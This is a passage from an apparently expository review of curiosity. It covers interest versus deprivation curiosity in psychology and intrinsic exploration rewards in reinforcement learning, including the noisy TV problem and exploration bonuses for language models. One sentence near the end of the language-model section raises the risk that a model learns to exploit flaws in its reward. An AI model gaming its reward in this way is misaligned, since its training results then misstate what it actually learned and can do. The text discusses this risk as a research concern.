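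Ten and colleagues conclude that the inverted U is a by-product of mechanisms that help people learn as much as they can, and that researchers shouldn't expect to find it everywhere. The first conclusion is plausible, but the agreement among the theories is weak evidence for it, because if all seven can produce the same curve, researchers can't tell from the curve which of them is true.

Confidence also doesn't reliably indicate what can be learned. In the four-room world, an agent whose curiosity depended only on confidence would be equally drawn to the new room and the static room, and it could stay in the static room indefinitely. Ten and colleagues mention this weakness, known as the noisy TV problem, and note that an agent can avoid it by basing its curiosity on changes in its competence.

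### Interest, deprivation, wanting and liking

People buy mystery novels, which is hard to explain if curiosity is unpleasant. Earlier theorists answered that a moderate amount of curiosity is pleasant, but that makes it hard to explain why readers want to reach the solution, since it ends the pleasure.

Golman and Loewenstein (2018), in *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom*, reply that people value becoming aware of good questions as well as answering them. Their example is a bird-watcher who would rather notice an unfamiliar songbird and learn its name than never know it existed. Noticing the bird opens an unpleasant gap in knowledge and learning the name closes it, but the bird-watcher ends up better off.

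Litman proposed that curiosity can be either pleasant (interest) or unpleasant (deprivation). His questionnaire measures how often a person experiences each type, on a scale from "almost never" to "almost always". *Inquisitive but not discerning* (Zedelius, Gross and Schooler, 2022) gives a sample item for each. The interest item is "I find it fascinating to learn new information". The deprivation item describes spending hours on a single problem because "I just can't rest without knowing the answer".

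In *Curiosity and the pleasures of learning* (2005), Litman connected the two types to a distinction from the neuroscience of appetite. Wanting is the pull towards something, and liking is the pleasure of getting it. They usually go together, but not always: an addict may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. Litman's model combines them as follows:

| | Low liking | High liking |
|---|---|---|
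| **Low wanting** | Indifference or boredom | Interest curiosity |
| **High wanting** | Need for certainty, whatever the answer | Deprivation curiosity |

Both types of curiosity are in the right-hand column, so they can motivate the same search. In the new room, one person might press the buttons because finding out how the box works would be fun, and another because the unexplained box bothers them. Both expect to enjoy finding the rule, and both may press the same buttons in the same order. They differ in how strongly they want the rule and how they feel until they find it.

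WAMC's *Is Curiosity a Positive or Negative Feeling* (2017) describes interest and deprivation as a balance of wanting and liking that can also shift within one person. Someone might choose a new television series out of interest, then watch the last episode because they can't bear not knowing how it ends.

The brain scans from the trivia experiment fit the idea that curious people anticipate a reward. The left caudate, a region that earlier studies had linked to anticipated reward, was more active when the students read questions that made them more curious. But this result doesn't distinguish interest from deprivation, because relief from an unpleasant feeling is also a reward. The location of the activity is uncertain because Kang and colleagues used a lenient statistical threshold in their whole-brain analysis.

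Better evidence for two types comes from another trivia experiment, published by Litman and colleagues in 2005 and described by Ten and colleagues. People who scored high on interest were more curious about questions whose answers they didn't know at all, while people who scored high on deprivation were more curious about questions whose answers were on the tip of their tongue. Neither score reliably predicted curiosity about the other kind of question. This pattern would be hard to explain if the two questionnaires measured the same thing.

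Ten and colleagues suggest that deprivation curiosity comes from uncertainty between competing answers, and interest curiosity from an expectation of success. The first suggestion fits poorly with the rest of their paper. Deprivation scores predicted curiosity in the tip-of-the-tongue state, which they say involves a strong feeling of nearly knowing but no conflict between answers. That feeling therefore seems a more likely source of deprivation curiosity. The experiment by Kang and colleagues can't test this, because they had so few tip-of-the-tongue responses that they excluded them.

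### How psychologists found the two types

The evidence that interest and deprivation are separate traits comes mostly from factor analysis. Researchers use this statistical method to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and they take each group as a sign of one underlying trait, or factor.

Litman began with Berlyne's terms, diversive and specific curiosity. In 2003, he and Charles Spielberger used the answers of 739 undergraduates to develop a scale of epistemic curiosity with a subscale for each. In 2004, Litman and Tiffany Jimerson added a questionnaire about curiosity as a feeling of deprivation.

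In 2006, 355 students (269 women and 86 men) completed these two questionnaires and four others. The deprivation questions formed one factor, and the 2003 scale and three other questionnaires, including one about perceptual curiosity, formed an interest factor. The two factors weren't fully separate, because one of the 2003 subscales overlapped with the deprivation questions. Later German studies supported the two types in samples of 395, 191 and 249 people.

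People who often feel interest curiosity also tend to feel deprivation curiosity. Zedelius and colleagues give the usual correlation between the two traits as 0.40 to 0.50, and they found 0.515 in their own first sample. Factor analysis can't show that these are the only two kinds of curiosity, because its results depend on which questions researchers choose to ask.

Todd Kashdan and colleagues asked about more aspects of curiosity and found five dimensions. Two of them, joyous exploration and deprivation sensitivity, are close to Litman's interest and deprivation curiosity. The others are social curiosity, thrill seeking and stress tolerance, which is a willingness to accept the anxiety that comes with anything new. It is debatable whether stress tolerance is a kind of curiosity or a condition for acting on it.

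*Dimensions, Measures, and Contexts in Psychological Investigations of Curiosity* (Yow, Ramsay and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 245 articles and found no agreement on the structure of curiosity. In 133 of them, researchers analysed several dimensions of curiosity separately, while in 34 they treated it as a single trait. The literature contains more than 30 measures of curiosity, some of which probably measure the same thing under different names.

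### Whether the types are new names for diversive and specific curiosity

Yow and colleagues suspect that interest curiosity is the same dimension as joyous exploration and the diversive subscale of 2003. Zedelius and colleagues describe interest as unspecific and deprivation as more specific. If they are right, Litman's types are close to the diversive and specific curiosity that other psychologists developed from Berlyne's work.

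The Japanese questionnaire that Nishikawa and colleagues translated into English gives some support to this view. It measures diversive and specific curiosity, but some of its items for specific curiosity would fit on Litman's deprivation scale. One is about thinking for many hours to solve a problem. Another is about feeling uneasy when unable to find the solution, even though specific curiosity need not be unpleasant according to the theory behind the questionnaire.

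The division into two factors fitted the British students' answers only moderately well at first, but the two subscales had different correlations with other traits:

| Trait | Diversive | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking fun | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Preference for order | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Enjoyment of thinking | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Openness to experience | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The need for closure is a dislike of uncertainty and ambiguity, and preference for order is one part of it. In one sample, Zedelius and colleagues found that the need for closure rose with deprivation curiosity and fell with interest curiosity. Specific curiosity therefore resembles deprivation curiosity in this respect, and diversive curiosity resembles interest curiosity, though the correlations with preference for order are weak.

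Other evidence counts against treating interest and deprivation as new names for diversive and specific curiosity. In the 2006 analysis, the interest factor included the perceptual questionnaire and the 2003 scale, which measures both specific and diversive curiosity. Interest therefore seems broader than diversive epistemic curiosity. Nishikawa and colleagues report that the 2003 specific and diversive subscales each had a correlation of −0.15 with a general tendency to be anxious. But deprivation curiosity is associated with more anxiety, anger and depression, so a questionnaire about specific curiosity can evidently miss what is distinctive about deprivation.

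Boredom, which Berlyne took to be a main cause of diversive exploration, also makes it hard to equate interest with diversive curiosity. Zedelius and colleagues had 516 people look 15 times at the same photograph of a house cut in half, and the viewers' pleasure in it declined. If interest were diversive curiosity, high scorers on interest would probably have tired of the picture faster, but they didn't. They did gain more pleasure than others when they saw the picture again after reading how the artist had made it. The reading gave them new information about a familiar picture, and enjoying that doesn't look much like seeking variety.

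Litman's distinction also differs from Berlyne's in concept, so neither can replace the other. Litman's is about feelings, while Berlyne's was about what would end the search. A person can enjoy working on one particular crossword clue, so specific curiosity can be pleasant. Diversive exploration can begin with a kind of deprivation, since boredom is unpleasant, although a bored person lacks stimulation rather than an answer. The two distinctions often coincide because a single unanswered question is more likely to bother someone than a general wish to learn.

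### Deprivation curiosity and false information

Both types involve a desire for knowledge, and Zedelius and colleagues tested whether both make people better informed. Their four online studies in the United States had 543, 525, 436 and 516 participants. They registered their plans in advance, but the difference between the types emerged from an unplanned analysis in the first study, so only the other three properly test that difference.

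One task asked people how familiar they were with real terms from history, geography, religion and politics, mixed with invented ones. In another, people judged how profound they found computer-generated sentences that sounded deep but meant nothing. In a third, they rated eight true and eight false news headlines on six-point scales for how likely each was to be true and how likely they were to share it.

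The table gives the change in each outcome per extra point on the four-point deprivation or interest scale, holding the other type of curiosity constant. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes zero means the data don't clearly show an effect.

| Outcome | Deprivation | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of invented terms claimed as familiar (first study) | 0.057 (0.022 to 0.092) | 0.016 (−0.025 to 0.057) |
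| Rated profundity of meaningless sentences (third study) | 0.354 (0.223 to 0.485) | 0.016 (−0.132 to 0.164) |
| Belief in false headlines (fourth study) | 0.179 (0.057 to 0.300) | −0.011 (−0.143 to 0.121) |
| Belief in true headlines (fourth study) | 0.044 (−0.075 to 0.162) | 0.027 (−0.101 to 0.156) |
| Willingness to share false headlines (fourth study) | 0.288 (0.138 to 0.439) | −0.020 (−0.184 to 0.144) |

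These effects are small. Moving from the bottom to the top of the deprivation scale would raise belief in false headlines by about half a point out of six. In the first study, people claimed to know one or two more of the 24 invented terms for each extra point of deprivation. That effect was smaller in the second study, not clearly present in the third, and reappeared in the fourth.

The results for belief are more convincing than those for sharing. People high in deprivation curiosity believed false headlines more but did not clearly believe true ones more, so they weren't just rating everything highly. But they were more willing to share both true and false headlines, by almost the same amount (0.268 points for true ones). They also rated meaningful sentences as more profound, and when Zedelius and colleagues accounted for this, the effect for meaningless sentences in the fourth study fell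 from 0.215 to 0.114.

Zedelius and colleagues think that people high in deprivation curiosity are too ready to accept information of any kind. They tested two other explanations, but deprivation scores had no clear relationship with a tendency to overrate oneself or with performance on puzzles that reward careful thinking. People high in deprivation curiosity also tended to be less willing to revise their beliefs, though this appeared on only one of the two questionnaires and in three of the four studies. Zedelius and colleagues suggest that both tendencies come from avoiding uncertainty, which leads such people to accept an answer quickly when they have none and then to keep it.

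Cause and effect may also run the other way. People high in deprivation curiosity did slightly worse on a trivia quiz in the second study, and someone who knows less will meet more questions they can't answer and more falsehoods they can't recognise. Zedelius and colleagues only measured curiosity, so they can't rule this out. An experiment could do so by giving some people an unanswered question to wonder about before they judge the headlines.

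## Epistemic curiosity as a reward for learning

Machine learning researchers have proposed four main rewards that make an agent behave as if it wanted to know things. One rewards outcomes that surprise the agent, another rewards observations that change its beliefs, a third rewards disagreement among several models it has trained, and the fourth rewards improvement in its predictions. These rewards tend to lead an agent to similar places when nothing is random, but they respond differently to a random stimulus.

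The four-room world can put numbers on the difference, given an assumption about how the agent learns. Suppose that before the first press of a button the agent considers every possible chance of red, from 0 to 1, equally likely. After $n$ presses, $k$ of which gave red, its prediction is

$$p(\text{red}) = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

For the left button in the lamp room, which gave red on all 100 presses, this comes to 101/102. In the new room $n$ and $k$ are both 0, so the prediction is 1/2. It is also 1/2 in the static room if exactly 50 of the 100 presses gave red.

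### Surprise and prediction error

An agent that has surprise as its reward works in a loop. Its world model predicts the next state, the agent acts, and the reward is the surprise of what follows:

$$r_t = -\log_2 p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The world model then trains on the outcome, so the same outcome is less surprising next time if the model can learn to predict it. Meanwhile, the policy shifts towards actions that led to large surprises.

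Pressing left in the lamp room gives red, as expected, and the surprise is log₂(102/101), or 0.014 bits. In the new room and the static room, the surprise is 1 bit. In the new room, it falls to 0.585 bits for a second red in a row and 0.126 bits for an eleventh. In the static room, it stays close to 1 bit however often the agent presses.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used this kind of reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them video games. A game screen has too many possible successors for a model to list a probability for each, so they used the squared prediction error:

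$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the current screen, $\phi$ turns a screen into a list of numbers called features, and $f$ is the world model's prediction of the next list. If errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, the squared-error reward differs from the surprise reward, the negative logarithm of the probability, only by a scale factor and an added constant.

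How well the agent learns depends heavily on the features it predicts. When Burda and colleagues used raw pixels, the agents did badly in every environment where they compared feature types, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with tree leaves in a breeze. Each leaf's position is very hard to predict, so an agent that had to predict pixels would keep watching the leaves, although their movement doesn't affect it. Pathak and colleagues wanted features that describe what the agent can control and what can affect it, such as another driver's car, but leave out the leaves.

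Their method trains two networks together. An inverse model predicts the action taken between two successive screens from the features of those screens, which trains the features to hold information useful for that prediction. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the reward is proportional to its squared error. The leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so they don't help the inverse model, and training doesn't favor features that include them.

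The same argument applies to the other driver's car if it also moves independently of the agent. The features may leave out the car even though it can hit the agent. Burda and colleagues mention this as a possible drawback of the method.

The feature-based reward did work despite one kind of noise. When Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of the agent's view of a 3-D maze with white noise, an agent with this reward still learned to reach the goal. An agent with a pixel-based reward struggled, though it had learned the same maze without the noise.

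### Information gain

Information gain can also serve as the reward. The agent then needs a spread of beliefs about $\theta$, which stands for the unknown facts about how the world works. In the four rooms, $\theta$ is the chance that a given button produces red. The reward is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

$$r_t = D\big[\,p(\theta \mid \text{history}, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\big\|\, p(\theta \mid \text{history})\,\big]$$

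The expected information gain from one press is found by the same subtraction as with the two coins. In the new room, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the next colour. If it knew the true value of $\theta$, it would have no uncertainty left when $\theta$ was 0 or 1, and would still have 1 bit when $\theta$ was 1/2. Averaged over all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1, the remaining uncertainty is $1/(2\ln 2)$, or 0.7213 bits. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.2787 bits.

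The same calculation for all three rooms gives:

| Bits | Lamp room | New room | Static room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next colour | 0.0795 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Average uncertainty if $\theta$ were known | 0.0735 | 0.7213 | 0.9930 |
| Expected information gain | 0.0060 | 0.2787 | 0.0070 |

The new room and the static room are equally unpredictable, but a press in the new room should teach the agent about 40 times as much. The expected gain from a press there declines with experience, falling to 0.05 bits after ten reds in a row.

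Nobody can calculate these beliefs exactly for a world model with thousands of adjustable numbers, or weights. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates them by giving each weight in a neural network a bell curve with its own mean and width. After each action, the algorithm works out how much the new observation would shift and narrow these curves, expresses the change as a divergence, and divides it by a typical recent value. It multiplies the result by a constant that controls how strongly it explores, then adds it to the task reward. From time to time, the network trains on a random sample of stored experience.

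They tested the method on simulated control tasks with very rare rewards. In one, a two-legged "cheetah" got no reward until it had moved forward five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goals, and agents given prediction error as a bonus also did poorly. Agents given information gain as the bonus succeeded in most cases.

Pathak and colleagues found the opposite order in 2017. In a maze where the goal was at least 270 steps away, the agent rewarded for their feature-based prediction error averaged a score of 100%, against 46.1% for the agent rewarded for information gain. Neither result shows which reward is better, because the prediction error that lost in 2016 did not use features from an inverse model. In the 2017 comparison, the two agents used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and the score for information gain came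 from another group's experiments.

### Disagreement among models

A cheaper way to estimate what an agent doesn't know is to train several world models and see where they disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, took this idea from active learning, where a program chooses which examples it would most like a person to label. They trained five models with different starting weights, each on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

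$$r_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert f_i(x_t,a_t) - \bar f(x_t,a_t) \rVert^2$$

where $\bar f$ is the average prediction of the $k$ models. In a place the agent knows well, all the models have had enough data to reach the same answer. In an unfamiliar place, they differ because of their different starting weights and samples.

If each model's prediction in the four rooms is a random draw from the agent's beliefs about $\theta$, the variance is 0.083 in the new room, 0.002 in the static room and 0.0001 in the lamp room. The static room scores low because a model trained on random outcomes learns to predict their average. All five models would predict the same 50% chance of red, even though none of them could reliably predict the next colour.

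Unlike surprise, disagreement does not depend on what happens next, so the agent can calculate it before acting. It can also calculate which small change in an action would increase the disagreement, without the slow trial and error of reinforcement learning. Pathak and colleagues tried this in 2019 on a real robot arm with objects on a table. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random movements and 1% for a policy rewarded for prediction error and trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. That policy differed in training method as well as reward, so the reward alone may not explain the gap.

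### Learning progress and compression progress

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) turned Schmidhuber's 1991 reward for improving the world model into a system for robots. The main difficulty was deciding which errors to compare.

The obvious measure of progress, the robot's recent error rate minus its present one, can reward a robot that has only changed activity. If an agent walked from the static room to the lamp room, its average surprise would fall from 1 bit to 0.014, and it would get a large reward for progress without having learned anything. Schmidhuber's agent avoided this by comparing its error in a situation with its earlier error in exactly the same situation. That is possible in a simulated grid, but a real robot never has exactly the same sensations twice.

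Oudeyer and colleagues therefore had the robot divide its experience into regions of similar situations. There is one region to begin with. When it contains too many examples, the algorithm splits it in two at the point that makes the examples within each half most alike, and it goes on splitting the halves in the same way. Every region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. Learning progress in a region is

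$$L = \bar e(t-\tau) - \bar e(t)$$

where $\bar e(t)$ is the average of roughly the last 25 errors there, and $\tau$ is typically 15 examples. The robot considers several possible actions and takes the one with the greatest expected progress. In these experiments it looked only one step ahead, which made its behaviour easier to interpret.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restated his idea in terms of data compression. The agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Its reward is the number of bits saved when it finds one:

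$$r_t = C(\text{history};\ \text{old model}) - C(\text{history};\ \text{new model})$$

where $C$ is the length of the encoded history. Ten reds from the left button in the new room take 10 bits to store for a model that gives even odds, but only 1.3 bits once the model predicts red with a probability of 11/12. The saving is 8.7 bits, leaving aside the cost of storing the model. A hundred presses in the static room take about 100 bits before and after any amount of study.

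Schmidhuber calls an unusually large improvement in compression a discovery. His example is the law of gravity, which is very short but greatly compresses observations of falling apples. An agent would get bored in permanent darkness, where it has nothing left to compress, and in front of white noise, which it cannot compress.

Compression progress and information gain are closely related. Houthooft and colleagues show that, for an ideal learner, compression progress equals the divergence used for information gain with the old and new beliefs swapped. After the first press in the new room, this reversed divergence is 0.44 bits, compared with 0.28 for information gain. In the static room, where each press barely changes the agent's beliefs, both are about 0.007. Houthooft and colleagues noticed no significant difference between the two in their experiments.

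The next table gives all the rewards for one more press. Learning progress here is the expected fall in surprise between that press and the following one.

| Reward | Lamp room | New room | Static room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise (bits) | 0.014 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.006 | 0.279 | 0.007 |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0.0001 | 0.083 | 0.002 |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0.0001 | 0.415 | 0 |

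Only someone who already knows how the box works can calculate the figure for learning progress in the new room. The agent has no past errors there to compare, so it must press a few times before it can measure any progress.

### The noisy TV problem

Surprise is the only reward in the table that doesn't distinguish the new room from the static room. As the agent learns the new room, its surprise there disappears, and the static room becomes the most rewarding place. This is the noisy TV problem, named after a television that shows random pictures. Even a perfect world model wouldn't help. As Burda and colleagues point out, the average surprise would equal the entropy of the outcomes, so the agent would look for the most random outcomes.

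Researchers tested how a television in a maze would affect an agent rewarded for prediction error. The agent had to find a goal in a maze of nine rooms, starting from the room furthest from the goal. It never got there with the task reward alone, but with an added bonus for prediction error it usually learned to get there every time. When the researchers added the television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random, learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

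The features from the inverse model had worked against white noise, but they did not solve the problem. A new picture on the television helps the inverse model guess that the agent has just changed the channel, so the features will include the picture. The agent can then produce unpredictable features at any time by changing the channel.

The colours in the static room don't reveal which button the agent pressed, so an inverse model trained only there could ignore them. But a model also trained in the lamp room would learn to use colour, because colour reveals the button there. If the agent used the same learned features in both rooms, the static room's colours would produce reward again.

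A curious learner can get stuck on a complicated process as well as a random one, because it can't tell them apart if it can't find the pattern. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that runs into a wall over and over because it can't predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would require knowing every physical property of the robot and the wall. Schmidhuber makes a similar point with the digits of π, which a very short program can generate but which look random to any simple statistical learner.

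In theory, rewards for information gain, disagreement and learning progress should not keep drawing an agent to random outcomes, because those outcomes eventually stop changing what the agent believes. Pathak and colleagues tested this for disagreement in 2019 with images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. The agent rewarded for disagreement also did better than the one rewarded for prediction error in the maze with the television, and about equally well without the television.

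"Eventually" can be a long time, though. By the lamp room's figures, an agent that has pressed each button 100 times in every room expects slightly more information from the static room (0.0070 bits) than from either of the others (0.0060). The information it actually gets differs far more, because another expected red in the lamp room provides only 0.00007 bits. Estimating a probability precisely takes much more data than confirming a fixed rule, so a random box stays slightly informative after a reliable one provides almost no new information. The rewards are tiny, but an agent with no better option will still pursue them.

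Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) describe a simulation in *From Curiosity to Competence* in which something like this may have happened. Their agent moved around a grid that contained patches of ice, where it slipped at random, and lava, which killed it. An agent with an information-gain reward discovered more of the grid than any other, but it kept returning to the ice to try to predict it and often slid into the lava. They measured information gain by how much an observation would change the agent's predictions. In the four rooms, this measure would give 0.08 bits for the new room and less than 0.001 for the static room, so in principle it can tell them apart. However, their agent treated a single observation as nearly conclusive, so an ordinary square offered little further reward after one visit, while a square of ice, with several possible outcomes, took many visits to reach that point.

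Mantiuk and colleagues also trained an agent with a neural network as its world model, for which they had to change the measure. They compared the network's prediction of the current state with what it inferred after seeing that state. Suppose a network in the static room predicts even odds for the colour and then sees red. Its probability for red rises from one half to one, a divergence of 1 bit, and this happens at every press. The measure is called information gain but behaves like surprise, because it records a change in beliefs about the present state rather than about how the world works.

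Approximations can bring the problem back in other ways. In the method of Houthooft and colleagues, the part of the reward that comes from the weights' means is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, g_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a step size, $\sigma_i$ is the remaining uncertainty about weight $i$, and $g_i$ is how strongly the latest outcome pulls on that weight. The pull grows with the prediction error, so random outcomes keep it large. The reward fades only if the uncertainties shrink as they should, and whether they do depends on the quality of the approximation.

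Disagreement has a similar weakness. Pathak and colleagues also tried replacing the five separate models with a single network and estimating its uncertainty by switching off random parts of it, a common shortcut called dropout. The agent explored less well. Several models with the same design could also make the same wrong prediction about something none of them was trained on, and the agent would then get no reward for investigating it.

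Measured learning progress can be due to chance. The robots of Oudeyer and colleagues predicted each outcome from the most similar past example. In the static room, these predictions would be wrong about half the time, at random. Two averages of 25 such errors, taken 15 presses apart, typically differ by about 0.11 by chance alone. A robot could therefore receive a reward each time its average error happened to fall, even if it had learned nothing. Averaging over more errors reduces this effect, but it also makes the robot slower to detect real progress.

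### Uncertainty bonuses for language models

In 2025, several groups added bonuses of this kind to the training of large language models. In such training, a model usually writes several answers to a problem, such as one in mathematics, a program checks them, and reinforcement learning makes correct answers more likely. The model may settle early on a few familiar approaches, and a bonus for exploration is meant to prevent that.

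*CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, rewards a model for writing an answer that it considered improbable. For an answer of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), the bonus is

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the question, $o_t$ is the token in position $t$ and $\pi$ is the model's own probability for it. This is the average surprise per token. The training procedure multiplies it by a constant and limits it to a fixed fraction of the size of the task reward.

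Suppose the fraction is a quarter. A correct answer worth 1 point can then earn at most 1.25. If a wrong answer is worth −1, an improbable one might score −0.75 while a confident one stays close to −1, so the procedure penalises confident mistakes most. If a wrong answer is worth 0, it earns no bonus, however improbable it is.

This bonus uses the same formula as surprise in a game, but it depends on how unlikely the model was to write what it wrote, rather than on an agent's predictions of what the world will do. In the four rooms, the equivalent would be a reward for pressing whichever button the agent seldom presses, whatever the light then does. The bonus encourages varied answers, but it doesn't measure whether the model has learned anything.

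A second bonus in the same method is closer to disagreement. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes it as the variance among several critics, networks that each estimate how much reward an answer will earn. The variance is in estimates of an answer's value, though, not in predictions of what will be observed next.

*Count Counts* (2025) bases its bonus on an estimate of the model's uncertainty over a whole answer, and most of the method is designed to limit that bonus. Adding up the standard deviations of the steps would greatly exaggerate the uncertainty of long answers. If each of 100 steps has an independent uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviations add up to 10, but the standard deviation of the total is only 1. The method also ignores isolated tokens with a high bonus and keeps only continuous stretches, because a bonus spread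 over too many tokens would encourage aimless exploration.

These precautions address a version of the noisy TV problem. A language model can always produce improbable text, just as the agent in the maze could always change the channel, so an unlimited bonus for improbability would favour nonsense. Checking the answers with a program provides some protection. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports that rewarding answers that differ from one another in the model's internal representations encourages exploration. It does not resolve how to encourage exploration where no program can check the answers, without the model learning to exploit flaws in the reward.

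If a model trained with a bonus solves more problems than it does after the same training without one, this shows that the bonus improved its search for answers, but not that the model was seeking knowledge.

### Whether these rewards are epistemic in Berlyne's sense

Surprise is a poor candidate for an epistemic reward, because only knowledge relieves Berlyne's epistemic curiosity. An agent rewarded for surprise could keep collecting the reward forever, even if its world model never learned anything. The agent is rewarded for seeing something it did not expect, so the reward belongs with perceptual curiosity.

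One can extend this objection to the other rewards. The world models in this section mostly predict the agent's next observation, such as a screen, a sensor reading or the colour of a light. An agent that gets better at predicting its observations has become more familiar with its stimuli. Perceptual curiosity also fades with familiarity, so a falling reward is not evidence that the curiosity was epistemic.

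The best reply is that information gain concerns $\theta$, not the observation. In the new room, the agent sees a red light and learns a rule about which button produces red. It stores the rule and, as Berlyne required of knowledge, can use it later, for example if someone offered it points for a green light. The light is only evidence for the rule, as it would be for a person who pressed the buttons to find out how the box worked.

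This reply succeeds if storing and using information is enough, but that standard may be too broad. A rat that learns which bar turns on a light also stores information that guides its later behaviour, yet Berlyne kept the term "epistemic" mostly for humans. His definition required the information to be stored as ideas. A table of probabilities or a set of network weights can predict the next colour without containing anything like the thought that the left button makes the light red.

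Of these rewards, compression progress is the closest to wanting to understand something. It has a stronger claim than information gain to be the counterpart of epistemic curiosity, because Berlyne allowed that thinking alone can satisfy such curiosity. Surprise always requires a new observation. An ideal learner rewarded for information gain can't earn anything by thinking either, since it has already drawn every conclusion its evidence supports. But if the colours in the static room followed the digits of π, an agent rewarded for compression progress could leave the room, work out the pattern from its stored history and earn a large reward without pressing another button.

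Some recent language agents resemble Berlyne's person who consults a book. The agent in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* operates phone apps. When it is uncertain in an unfamiliar app, it looks up outside information and writes itself a reference card. The card is in words and guides the agent's later actions, so it fits Berlyne's definition of knowledge better than a set of weights does. However, uncertainty only triggers the search, and the agent receives no reward for what it finds out.

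## Diversive curiosity as a reward for novelty and variety

Rewards for learning depend on what an agent predicts or believes. Other rewards are given regardless of this, for visiting places where the agent has seldom been or for behaviour that keeps changing. These are the closest that machine learning has to Berlyne's diversive exploration.

### Visit counts

The simplest novelty bonus is

$$r = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

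where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, including the present one, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus relative to the task reward. The square root comes from statistics. The likely error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the bonus roughly follows how wrong the agent could still be about a state.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and each press counts as a visit to the room. After 200 presses, the lamp room has a bonus of 1/√200, or about 0.07. The new room has a bonus of 1 on the first visit, so the agent goes there. It also stays longer than an agent seeking information would. After 100 presses of one button, the bonus is still a tenth of its first value, while the expected information gain has fallen to about a fiftieth.

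The static room's score depends on what counts as a state. If the whole room is one state, its bonus after 200 presses is 0.07, the same as the lamp room's. But suppose a panel of 100 lights, each red or green at random, replaces the single light. The panel has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰, so it will practically never repeat one.

| What counts as a state | Lamp room | New room, first visit | Static room |
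|---|---|---|---|
| The room | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 |
| The room and the colour of its one light | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| The room and the exact pattern, with a panel in the static room | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the static room keeps giving the full bonus at every press. This is the noisy TV problem again, even though the agent makes no predictions.

Game screens cause the same difficulty, because an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model that gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the agent sees it, and $\rho'$ its probability after the model has trained on it once more. If these probabilities came from a tally of visits, they would equal $\hat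 N/\hat n$ and $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$, where $\hat n$ is the total number of visits to all screens. Solving for the number of visits to this screen gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

A familiar screen barely changes the model, so a smaller rise in probability gives a higher pseudo-count. The pseudo-count is 8.9 if the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.11, and 90 if it rises only to 0.101.

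A screen can have a positive pseudo-count on its first appearance if it resembles earlier ones. Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, although the cars were in different positions each time.

A pseudo-count can also make noise familiar, but slowly. Suppose the model treats each of the 100 lights separately, and each has been red half the time. After 200 presses, the pseudo-count of the next pattern is only 1.6, which gives a bonus of about 0.8. The bonus takes about 20,000 presses to fall to 0.07.

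Bellemare and colleagues also proved that, for a suitable model, the information gain from a screen is never more than $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$. They concluded that an agent with the square-root bonus explores at least as much as one rewarded for information gain. But this information is about how often each screen appears, so an agent could gain a lot of it without learning what follows from each action or how to do anything.

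### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured novelty without counting. Their method uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x)$. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to produce the same list, and its error is the reward:

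$$r = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

A network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so a large error in predicting the target's outputs suggests that the observation is new, even though the outputs themselves have no meaning. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The more images of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new ones.

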